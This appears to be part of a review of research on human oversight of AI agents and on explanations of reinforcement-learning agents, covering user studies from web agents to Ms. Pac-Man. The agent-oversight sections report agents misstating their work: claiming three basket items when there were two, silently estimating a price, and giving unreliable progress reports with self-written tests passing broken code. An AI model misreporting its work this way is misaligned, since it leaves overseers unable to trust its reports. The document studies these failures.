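Molaei and colleagues used recordings from a study of human drivers. In one expert description, the driver takes her eyes off the road to rummage in the glove compartment, then runs over a kerb. The scenes were real and the answers were known, but, as in the Frogger videos of human play, there was no policy to explain. Molaei and colleagues could therefore test people's understanding of the events on the road, but not of how an autonomous car decides.

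### Planning and watching with language-model agents

Agents built on large language models now book travel, search the web and write software, so researchers can study people supervising real tasks. These agents usually describe their plans and actions in plain English, but the person supervising may not know what a correct result looks like.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four kinds of oversight. The developers set limits in advance, planned together with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Experiments have tested versions of the last three.

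*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and booking flights. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan, approve or correct each action, do both or do neither. Three of the six starting plans contained flaws. The tasks ran in a simulation with a known correct sequence of actions, so the researchers had some of the control that a toy domain gives.

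The researchers asked people whether they trusted each plan and scored the answers as follows:

| Plan | Person trusts it | Person does not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Top quality | 1 | 0 |
| Any flaw | 0 | 1 |

This measures whether trust is deserved, not how high it is. Getting involved helped people fix flawed plans and execution errors, but did not make their trust more accurate. It also took a lot of mental effort, lowered confidence and made the plan worse in some tasks. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, so the results on plan quality are out of date. People's difficulty in recognising a plausible but wrong plan is more likely to persist.

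*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people using websites themselves with people supervising an agent on the same sites. The sites contained 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are designs that steer visitors against their interests. Supervisors avoided ten kinds more often than people working alone did. For example, avoidance of harmful default settings rose from 33% to 80%. Avoidance stayed at 100% for four kinds and fell for two. These percentages come from small groups, and people often escaped a dark pattern by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, without identifying the pattern.

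Supervisors also answered "no" more often when asked whether they had been aware of a dark pattern (66% of answers, compared with 59% among people working alone). They tended to look only at the products and pages the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." The screen showed what the agent was doing but not why, and thirteen participants said they had to work out its reasons themselves, which took attention away from the website.

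### Reviewing an agent's answers

Many people would rather leave an agent to work and then check the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that controls a web browser, in three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked at a large technology firm and had some familiarity with agents, so they probably had an advantage over the general public.

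In the first study, participants used the agent for set tasks and could check its work as they liked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Six times, the agent failed to find the children's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another case, the agent reported that it had put three items in a shopping basket. The participant believed it, though the basket held two.

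The second study tested three ways of summarizing an agent's completed work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited answer linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The summaries came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Several people who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. Most explanations of agents describe their process, and in this study that description gave people a reason to stop checking.

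In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that added the specification to the agent's full record and linked each requirement to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. People who spotted an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display (4.8 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale).

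Judging by the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers, so the new display helped people check answers faster and feel more confident, but not catch more mistakes. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Some answers could not be judged against a single standard. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and participants who noticed disagreed about which price to use. Other participants changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the results. Everyday requests often have this problem, which a maze with one exit avoids.

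### Checking code that appears to work

Software allows a cleaner test because researchers can plant a fault and see whether participants fix it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six tasks each. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function, and participants could read it, run it, change it or question the agent. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and two had a fault that the check missed. The instructions warned participants that a solution could pass the check and still be wrong.

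Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had fixed the fault. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time may have been spent on the repair itself.

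A visible failure made people more careful, but the effect may not have lasted. Participants fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with a failed check, but in 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The results depended heavily on the task. Participants fixed the silent fault in 75% of attempts at a billing task but only 8% of attempts at another task. A study that used only one of these tasks would have made people seem either good at checking agents or very bad at it. Skill mattered too, with success rates of 17% for beginners and 57% for advanced programmers. Even the beginners could write simple scripts, which many people who ask an agent for software cannot do.

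Letting an agent write the code may also leave people less able to check it later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who had an agent write code for them with people who used a chatbot and wrote the code themselves. The agent users completed the initial web development task more accurately but understood their code less well. People still preferred the agents.

### People who cannot read the code

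Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied people who had to rely entirely on explanations. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. A language model wrote and ran code to analyse 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company, then described its methods and results in plain language. The researchers corrected the descriptions where necessary to make them faithful to the code, complete and readable.

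Participants had several reasons to be critical. Each of the eight tasks carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. Even so, the ten people in the first survey did not consistently find any of the flaws, and each missed some that could have led to bad decisions.

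Spotting many of the flaws required no technical knowledge. When the model was asked for the best price between $800 and $1,200, it tested only $1,000, and half the participants noticed. Although they worked in marketing, most missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. They were better at spotting errors in an explanation than omissions.

In a second survey, 18 people read descriptions divided into clear steps, and some of the descriptions also listed alternative methods. Eight of nine people who saw only the steps noticed the problem with the price, compared with four of nine who also saw alternatives, perhaps because the extra technical detail overwhelmed them. On four other tasks, though, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws.

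These explanations were faithful and in plain language, so they avoided the two usual complaints about explanations for non-experts, but people still could not use them to check the work reliably. An explanation can accurately describe a bad method, and readers need some idea of a better method to notice that it is bad.

Some faults never show up in what a program visibly does, so a customer could try every button in an application and be satisfied with it despite those faults. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that more than 70% of the working code that agents produced in its tests had exploitable security holes. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined publicly available applications that people had built by describing them to an AI, and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them.

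Automatic tests are the usual remedy, but *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) says they may not suit non-technical users, and someone still has to check whether the tests capture what the user meant. Tests can also mislead specialists. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes agents that often gave unreliable reports of their own progress. In one case, a program for building software from source code passed every test the agents had written for it, but at first could build little more than a simple program. The researchers later tested it by building the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages.

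## What non-experts can predict and compare with an explanation's help

Non-experts' judgements about an agent are easier to score when it plays a game than when it writes code. Seven experiments published between 2019 and 2025 used games and grid worlds to measure how explanations affect these judgements. Participants predicted an agent's next move, worked out what it valued, chose the better of two agents or looked for the cause of a failure. Most experiments found that explanations helped somewhat, but how much depended heavily on the type of judgement, and choosing between agents was the hardest to improve.

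### Predicting the next move

Anderson and colleagues built a strategy game in which all participants could judge the same decisions. The agent controls a tank on a map with four quadrants and must attack the object in one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. The 124 participants were Oregon State University students who were not majoring in computer science and had never taken an AI course, although 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours.

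At each of 14 decision points, participants first predicted which object the agent would attack. They then saw its actual choice and, depending on their group, saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Because the explanation came after the prediction, it could help only with later predictions.

No group predicted best overall, and no group improved during the session. At four decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, which left little room for improvement. At two others, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At three more, people with both kinds of explanation did worst and people with neither did best. In one of these cases, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Another, with both kinds, tried to consider the agent's own health, who was friend or enemy,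 and the enemies' health, and picked the wrong target.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, describes one habit of the agent that reward bars did seem to reveal. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy on the map. Many people expected it to rescue a friendly city from a tank, and 77% predicted one such decision wrongly. At all three decisions involving enemy tanks, people who had seen reward bars predicted better than people who had not. An average over all 14 decisions would have hidden this pattern, but the researchers noticed it afterwards and in only three decisions, so it needs a separate test.

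In the same year as the original experiment, Madumal and colleagues found a clearer gain in StarCraft II. Their explanations trace a chain of causes from an action to the agent's goal. The researchers draw a diagram of which quantities affect which, and software estimates the strength of each link from the agent's training. If a participant asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the software answers that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The software drops the middle links of longer chains to keep answers short.

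The 120 participants, recruited online, were split into four groups of 30. People given the causal explanations averaged 10.90 points out of 16, compared with 8.53 for people given no explanation. With a more detailed version of the diagram, the average was 10.20, which was not significantly better than with no explanation. With an older method, which lists the quantities an action is likely to change, the average was 8.97.

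When the researchers stopped giving points for "I don't know", the average score for people without explanations fell only to 8.47, so they had hardly used that answer. They predicted about 53% of the moves correctly, compared with 68% for people with the causal explanations.

Participants also rated their trust in the agent, including their confidence in it and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed, and none of these ratings differed significantly between groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take longer to build, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player. If the agent played poorly, participants had no reason to trust it more.

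Someone has to draw the causal diagram by hand, which was manageable for a simplified game with four actions and nine quantities. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, rely less on such prior knowledge. They train extra networks, called influence predictors, alongside the agent. Each one follows a single source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object, and learns from this target:

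U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c. The formula is like the one for Q-values, but it leaves out all other rewards and removes any minus sign, so a high value means a strong influence, whether good or bad. Suppose stepping on a dangerous square gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9. The influence of that square is 1 for the move onto it, 0.9 for the move before and 0.81 for the move before that. Software compares the average influence along the agent's route with the average along the route the user expected, then puts the difference into words. For example, the user might read that going down would take the agent near dangerous blue obstacles and that going up feels safer.

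The 81 participants had to predict whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some coloured shapes in its path were dangerous, but participants did not know which. The researchers rigged the first round by deciding which shape was dangerous only after each person had answered, so that everyone was wrong and had something to learn. They then kept the same shape dangerous for two more rounds, which they scored:

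| Explanation | People who got both rounds right |
|---|---|
| Influences in words | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average Q-value of each route | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant, but the new explanations did not significantly outperform the other two kinds. The task was also very easy to explain, since participants needed to learn only which colour to avoid, and the explanation named it. The result is good evidence that non-experts can apply a plainly worded fact about an agent to a new situation, but weak evidence that they can learn a complicated policy this way.

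Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, compared two ways of choosing a counterfactual scene. *GANterfactual-RL* changes as little of the original scene as possible, but two scenes that look alike may still be many moves apart, for instance if a wall stands between them. RACCER instead searches through sequences of moves and favours scenes that the agent can reach quickly, by actions it is likely to take, and in which it will probably still choose the alternative action.

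The test took place on a five-by-five grid where an agent has to shoot a dragon. Trees and walls can block its line of fire and grow back after it clears them. The researchers recruited 153 people and analysed the 121 who passed attention checks. For each of two agents, participants studied ten scenes with counterfactuals, then predicted the agent's action in ten new scenes without any. They were right 76% of the time after seeing RACCER's counterfactuals and 71% after seeing the other kind. The difference was statistically significant but small, about one extra correct answer in 20. Everyone received counterfactuals, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than just watching the agent.

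### Working out what an agent values

Someone may misjudge individual moves and still understand an agent's general strategy. After the 14 predictions, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent made decisions. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: that the agent acted consistently, tried to maximise its score, attacked enemies instead of friends, and preferred large, healthy targets. They also gave a small bonus for subtler insights and took off a little for mistakes.

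Only the group with both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group with neither, by about 23 points judging from the published figures. Taken together, participants who saw reward bars, with or without maps, also scored significantly higher than those who did not. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086; the usual threshold is 0.05).

The two explanations seem to have drawn attention to different things. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen saliency maps. Only eight people noticed that the agent put too much weight on avoiding harm to its allies, and all eight had seen reward bars. While learning, the agent had sometimes attacked allies at random, and its predictions still included the penalties. The agent's behaviour rarely revealed this fault, so reward bars gave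 people information they could hardly have got by watching.

The extra understanding took more effort and time. People with reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than people with saliency maps alone. People with both ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with ten in the other three groups combined. They may also have benefited from seeing more saliency maps, not just from the combination, because Anderson and colleagues showed them up to four rows of maps, compared with one row for the group that saw only maps.

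Later work supports reward bars more strongly than saliency maps. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether saliency maps add anything to a policy summary. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One had the usual rewards, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants, recruited online, watched short videos of each agent's play. Some participants saw five randomly chosen moments, and others saw five chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids near-duplicates. Half of each group saw the videos with green saliency maps.

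The researchers also had to change how HIGHLIGHTS measures importance. The original formula subtracts the worst Q-value from the best. Their agents had nine actions to choose from and hardly ever tried some of them, so the worst Q-value could be arbitrary. They subtracted the second-highest value instead:

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

Participants selected up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for relevant objects and losing points for irrelevant ones. Their average totals for the three agents were:

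| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Chosen by importance | 2.50 | 2.55 |

The choice of clips made a significant difference both with and without maps, but adding maps made no significant difference. Participants also described each strategy in writing. Those who saw the important clips did somewhat better with maps (2.13 points) than without (1.50), but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.088). The result in Anderson's experiment fell short of significance by almost the same margin, and a small benefit from maps remains possible.

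Many participants appear to have ignored the maps, since fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting. Others misread it. In trial runs, an agent whose attention was spread across the screen had not yet learnt which information mattered, but some people assumed it was playing well because it considered more information.

Huber's experiment had no group without clips, so it can show that important moments are more informative than random ones, but not how much people would have known without either. *GANterfactual-RL* included a control group. Everyone saw five important scenes from each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents and the action the agent took in each. Two groups also had a slider under each scene that gradually changed it into a counterfactual one, generated by either the new method or an older one. The new method trains a network to turn,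 for example, a scene in which the agent would go left into one in which it would go right, much as other networks turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras.

Participants earned a point for each agent if they picked the object that its rewards emphasised and no others, though also picking Pac-Man was allowed. The control group averaged 0.80 out of 3, the group with the older counterfactuals 1.18 and the group with the new ones 1.65. The new counterfactuals group scored about twice as high as the control group, a highly significant difference.

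Many such pictures were wrong. In separate tests, the new method's scenes made these agents switch to the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time, and the older method's scenes 20% to 28%. The researchers had expected the older pictures to mislead people, but the people who saw them scored higher than the control group, so an inaccurate explanation can still improve people's answers. Perhaps the pictures tended to alter the objects that affected the agent's choices, so people could learn which objects those were even when the altered scene would not have changed its action.

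The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people assigned to the new counterfactuals, but nobody from the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual, which could not apply to the control group. Excluding inattentive people from only one group could exaggerate the benefit, but it cannot account for all of it, because the average for all 30 would have been 1.27 even if those seven had scored zero.

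*GANterfactual-RL* also cites an experiment by Septon and colleagues in which people with reward bars scored 60% of the maximum on a similar task. By comparison, 1.65 out of 3 is 55%, and people with saliency maps in Huber's experiment scored 37%. These percentages are only roughly comparable because Huber's team deducted points for wrong objects. Reward bars require developers to split the reward function before training, whereas counterfactual pictures can explain an existing agent.

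### Choosing the better agent

People who buy or use an agent may care less about its next move than about whether it is better than another agent. Huber and colleagues treat this choice as a test of appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do. They showed participants videos of two agents without the score and asked which one they would like to play on their behalf. They paid a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice.

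Earlier experiments by Amir and Amir, with 40 and 48 people, found that clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS helped people pick the better of two Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time. Huber and colleagues largely confirmed this finding with agents that had trained equally long for different rewards. Without saliency maps, people chose correctly 70% of the time after watching important clips and 54% after watching random ones, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With maps, the figures were 71% and 65%, which did not differ significantly.

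Counterfactuals have not produced a similar gain. Participants in *GANterfactual-RL* chose which agent would score more points and which would survive longer. They could reread their own descriptions of the agents and look at the explanations again, but neither kind of counterfactual led to significantly better choices than no explanation. The researchers point out that people need to know which strategy works as well as which strategy an agent uses. Many assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but in Ms. Pac-Man a reckless agent can earn many points by eating blue ghosts.

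That cannot be the whole reason, because the choice in Gajcin and Dusparic's experiment required little knowledge of strategy. One agent took longer routes to keep costs down, and the other hurried regardless of cost. Participants only had to say which they would choose to save money and which to save time. They answered correctly 53% of the time (67 of 126) after seeing RACCER's counterfactuals and 59% of the time (68 of 116) after seeing the other kind. The agents differed most clearly at walls, which one walked around and the other chopped down. Participants studied the agents one after the other, so they had to notice how the first handled walls and remember it when they judged the second.

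Clips may work better for this judgement because they show how an agent behaves over several moves, whereas a counterfactual concerns a single decision. None of the experiments compared the two directly, so this explanation is unproven. The control group in *GANterfactual-RL* had also seen scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, so the study tested whether counterfactuals improved on information that was already useful.

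### Finding the cause of a failure

The largest gain comes from an experiment in which people had to find out what had gone wrong. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) wanted explanations to help people who cannot retrain an agent but can change its surroundings. For example, if a robot ignores a pallet because it is the wrong colour, a worker who knows this can swap the pallet.

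Their method uses a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. Some agents already learn such a model to practise without acting in the real environment. The researchers train a second network on the same recordings in reverse, to predict what the world looked like before an action. A user says what the agent should have done. The forward model then predicts the result, and the reverse model works backwards from it to a scene in which the agent would have taken that action. The user sees this scene next to the real one.

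Seventy people recruited online watched agents fail to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, to stop participants from relying on what they knew about coffee. Each agent had trained in one fixed layout, and the researchers then moved, blocked or removed something in it. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the agent's attempt. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a picture of what the agent had expected at each of those moments.

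To name the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was right, so random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time.

| What had changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary object was missing | 3% | 27% |
| A necessary object was in a new place | 33% | 86% |
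| Something blocked a necessary object | 27% | 62% |
| A necessary object was missing | 42% | 84% |
| All four cases | 27% | 65% |

All these differences were significant. The explanation group took no longer to answer and reported less mental effort, unlike the people who struggled with both maps and bars in Anderson's experiment. The explanation group also reported more trust, even though every agent they had watched had failed. At least one of the trust questions asked about "the tool", so some people may have been rating the error report rather than the agent.

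The experiment suited the explanations very well. The researchers deliberately trained brittle agents and made sure that one of the four snapshots came from the moment when the agent went wrong. Every failure had a single cause that a picture could show. Participants with explanations could compare two pictures and spot the difference, which is much easier than working out what the agent expected. Spotting the difference is still useful, and the case where an unnecessary object was missing shows that it was not always easy. Singh and colleagues suggest that people could then fix the agent's surroundings, but they did not ask anyone to try.

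### How far the results can be compared

Five of the seven experiments included a group without explanations:

| Judgement | Experiment | Change compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Next move | Anderson and colleagues | No consistent difference |
| Next move | Madumal and colleagues | From 53% to 68% correct |
| Next move | Alabdulkarim and colleagues | From 73% to 93% correct, counting each round separately |
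| What the agent values | Anderson and colleagues | About 23 points higher, with 100 for all four main ideas |
| What the agent values | *GANterfactual-RL* | From 27% to 55% of the available points |
| Better agent | *GANterfactual-RL* | No significant difference |
| Cause of a failure | Singh and colleagues | From 27% to 65% correct |

The explanations cannot be ranked by the size of these gains. Random guessing would be right half the time in the up-or-down task but only one time in 16 when diagnosing a failure, so the second task left far more room for improvement. Some explanations also came closer to stating the answer. People learnt which colour was dangerous, or saw a picture of the missing object, whereas Anderson's participants had to work out a strategy from charts.

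Differences between the samples could also matter. Anderson's participants were students, mostly with experience of strategy games, who spent up to two hours in a laboratory. Madumal's were online workers who rated their experience of StarCraft II at about 2 out of 5 and spent around 40 minutes on the study. Experienced players may predict well without help, which would leave less for an explanation to add. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between experience and scores, but their version of the game differed from the standard one. Huber's sample included 19 people who had taken an AI course or done AI research, so not all of its participants were non-experts.

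Four experiments avoid most of these problems because the same people made several judgements about the same agents. In Huber's experiment, showing important clips instead of random ones helped people both name what an agent valued and choose the better agent, although the improvement in choosing was significant only without saliency maps. In the other three, people improved on one judgement but not on another. The students with both maps and bars described the agent's strategy better but did not predict its moves better overall. The people with the new counterfactual pictures were twice as good at naming what an agent valued, but no better at choosing between agents. RACCER's counterfactuals led to slightly better predictions than the alternative, but not to better choices. Researchers who test only one of these judgements could therefore be wrong about how well people would do on another.

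## Whether ratings of an explanation track its usefulness

A rating takes a few seconds to collect, whereas a test needs trained agents, prepared scenes and known answers. If people gave their highest ratings to the explanations that helped them most, researchers could often skip the test. Several teams have collected both ratings and test scores from the same people, so they could check whether higher ratings go with higher scores.

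### Four explanations of Ms. Pac-Man

The most direct comparison for game-playing agents comes from the Ms. Pac-Man experiment by Towers and colleagues, in which 100 people tried to identify an agent's goal. The four agents had learnt to eat dots, to eat energy pills and the ghosts that these turn blue, to survive, or to lose a life quickly. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

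- A similar-play video shows what the agent did from a similar position during its training.
- A reward forecast gives, in words and a chart, the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps.
- A next-action description states in words what the agent will do next.
- A saliency map highlights what most influenced that action.

The table sets accuracy beside participants' average ratings, from 1 to 5, for overall confidence, ease of identifying the goal and understanding.

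| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-play video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-action description | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The video came first on every measure. The reward forecast came second for accuracy but last on all three ratings. Participants rated the next-action description almost as highly as the video for understanding, although their accuracy with it was little better than guessing.

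A group of guessers would rarely score exactly 25%. Each kind of explanation received 400 answers, so if the answers were independent, the standard error of a guessed score would be:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) = 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points

People who guessed would therefore score between about 21% and 29% in 95 out of 100 such experiments. The scores for the saliency map and the next-action description fall within that range. The score for the reward forecast is more than four standard errors above 25%, and the score for the video is almost 13 standard errors above it.

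The answers were not quite independent, because each person gave four of them and five people answered each question. If each person's four answers had a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the standard error would rise to about 2.5 points. An unclear scene could also have misled all five people who saw it. The video would probably still rank first, but both problems make the smaller differences less certain.

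The results for individual people show the same pattern. With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of four questions right, compared with nine for the reward forecast, eight for the next-action description and five for the saliency map. Someone guessing would get at least three right about 5% of the time.

### One goal that gave itself away

The reward forecast came second mainly because its negative rewards helped participants identify the agent that was trying to lose a life, which they did in 50.5% of answers. For the other three goals, they had to connect the size and frequency of positive rewards to a particular way of playing. Their average accuracy on those three works out at 29.7%. With 300 answers, the standard error for guessing is 2.5 percentage points, so this accuracy is just within the range that guessing could produce.

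The low ratings therefore look more reasonable than the overall accuracy suggests. Participants said the forecast made goals hard to identify, and for three of the four goals they did find it hard. But a developer who saw only the ratings would have missed the forecast's one real use, which was to reveal an agent that was trying to fail.

The next-action description also did well on only one goal. Participants were right 46.5% of the time when the agent was trying to survive, and about 23% of the time for the other three goals. But participants given this explanation tended to choose "survive", which would have made many of their answers for that goal right whatever the explanation contained.

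With the video, accuracy varied less between goals, from 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts to 40.5% for eating dots, and participants often confused those two goals. With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. For example, when the agent was trying to lose a life, 37 of 100 answers were that it wanted to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people thought mattered for a goal differed from those the network used. The maps were made with a method from Puri and colleagues, who found that chess players solved more puzzles with such maps than without them, so an explanation can be useful for one task but not another.

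### Confident and wrong

Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those 859 were right. With the video, accuracy generally rose with confidence. Participants were right 31% of the time when unconfident, 56% when confident and 60% when very confident. The exception was the five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were right.

Greater confidence did not mean greater accuracy with the next-action description. Accuracy was between 28% and 30% for unconfident, neutral and confident answers, and 21% for the 48 very confident ones. Towers and colleagues describe accuracy as falling at each step up in confidence, but it was nearly the same across the middle levels, and the differences at the ends are based on few answers.

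They conclude that ratings give very weak or even misleading information about whether an explanation works. Their data support this for the three less accurate explanations, but the most accurate one also got the highest ratings. Four methods are too few to establish how often that would happen. The survey also had no attention checks after its opening comprehension questions, and several participants said the task or the explanations confused them. Careless answers would weaken any link between ratings and accuracy.

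### Reasons that contain no information

Placebic explanations offer a more controlled test, because researchers know in advance that they contain nothing useful. The idea comes from a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed.

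Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Ten were told that the app used the details to work out her calorie and nutritional needs.

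On a five-point scale, the median rating for trust in the algorithm and its recommendations was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. On most of the other trust questions, the placebic and real groups had the same median. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch, but four people in each of the other groups did.

With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues described the results but did not test them for significance. The placebic text also had some content, since it told people that following the recommendation would give them the best result. Still, the results were a good reason to compare explanations with placebic ones as well as with none. Pičulin et al. (2025), in *Position*, say that most researchers do not make such comparisons, and criticise user studies of explainable AI for lacking baselines and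 placebo explanations.

### What the chess experiment can support

Shymanski and colleagues made that comparison in their chess experiment, in which people with useful explanations scored higher on the test puzzles than people with placebic ones but were no more satisfied. The researchers had made five predictions:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Placebic explanations satisfy people more than none | Not supported |
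| Placebic and useful explanations satisfy people about equally | No significant difference, which the researchers count as support |
| Useful explanations lead to better test scores than none | Not supported |
| Useful explanations lead to better test scores than placebic ones | Supported |
| People recognise that useful explanations explain more | Not supported |

The first failure matters because the researchers had expected almost any coherent explanation to please people. They suspect their explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever a new message appeared. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people were less satisfied with causal explanations than with counterfactual ones or no explanation.

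The placebic explanations seemed to help during practice, when the software was still recommending moves. The group that received them averaged 0.130, significantly better than the 0.119 of the group without explanations. Once the recommendations stopped, the placebic group's average fell by 21%, while the average of the group with useful explanations rose by 2%.

The heavy filtering of test attempts weakens the evidence. It removed some of the worst performances, which are part of what a test should measure, and cut the number of people with test scores from 97 to 70. The ratings came from 96 people, so some came from participants whose scores the researchers had excluded. The filtering did not obviously favour any group, since it removed 43% to 44% of the attempts in each.

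The finding of equal satisfaction has a different problem, which is that the lack of a significant difference does not show that two groups are equal. The study may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose that ratings on the seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2. With 32 people in the placebic group and 35 in the useful group, the standard error of the difference would be:

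1.2 × √(1/32 + 1/35) = 0.29 points

If useful explanations raised satisfaction by half a point, an experiment of this size would produce a significant difference only about 40% of the time.

### A test for equal satisfaction

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) followed up in *Beyond Satisfaction* with a larger sample of 189 people and a direct test for equality. Participants chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, to get the most money over their lives. After each of ten practice decisions, everyone saw the best age. One group also read useful explanations, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later". Another read placebic ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run".

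In ten further scenarios without help, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The useful-explanation group was significantly more accurate than the placebic group. Its advantage in accuracy over the group without explanations fell just short of significance, but it earned significantly larger bonuses than that group, and bonuses depended on accuracy.

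To test for equality, researchers first choose the largest difference they will ignore. Shymanski and colleagues chose half a point on a seven-point scale, then tested whether the difference between the placebic and useful groups was significantly above −0.5 and significantly below +0.5. Satisfaction with the AI agent narrowly passed this test (p = 0.048). Satisfaction with the practice section and the rating of how much the explanations helped did not pass, so for these two ratings the results establish neither a difference nor equality.

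People were about equally happy with an agent that taught them something and one that didn't. But they rated the useful explanations as somewhat more helpful, and a larger study might confirm that difference. The result therefore doesn't show that ratings cannot distinguish useful explanations from empty ones.

Two of the ratings were also related to accuracy. People with smaller average errors tended to be more satisfied with the practice section (correlation between error and rating of −0.39) and to rate the explanations as more helpful (−0.32), but these ratings accounted for only about 15% and 10% of the variation in error.

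Participants saw their error and bonus after every test answer, then filled in the questionnaire. They may have given high ratings because they knew they had done well, whatever explanation they had read. Shymanski and colleagues interpret the correlations the same way, pointing out that ratings followed performance more closely than they followed the kind of explanation.

### Text and trees on a simulated highway

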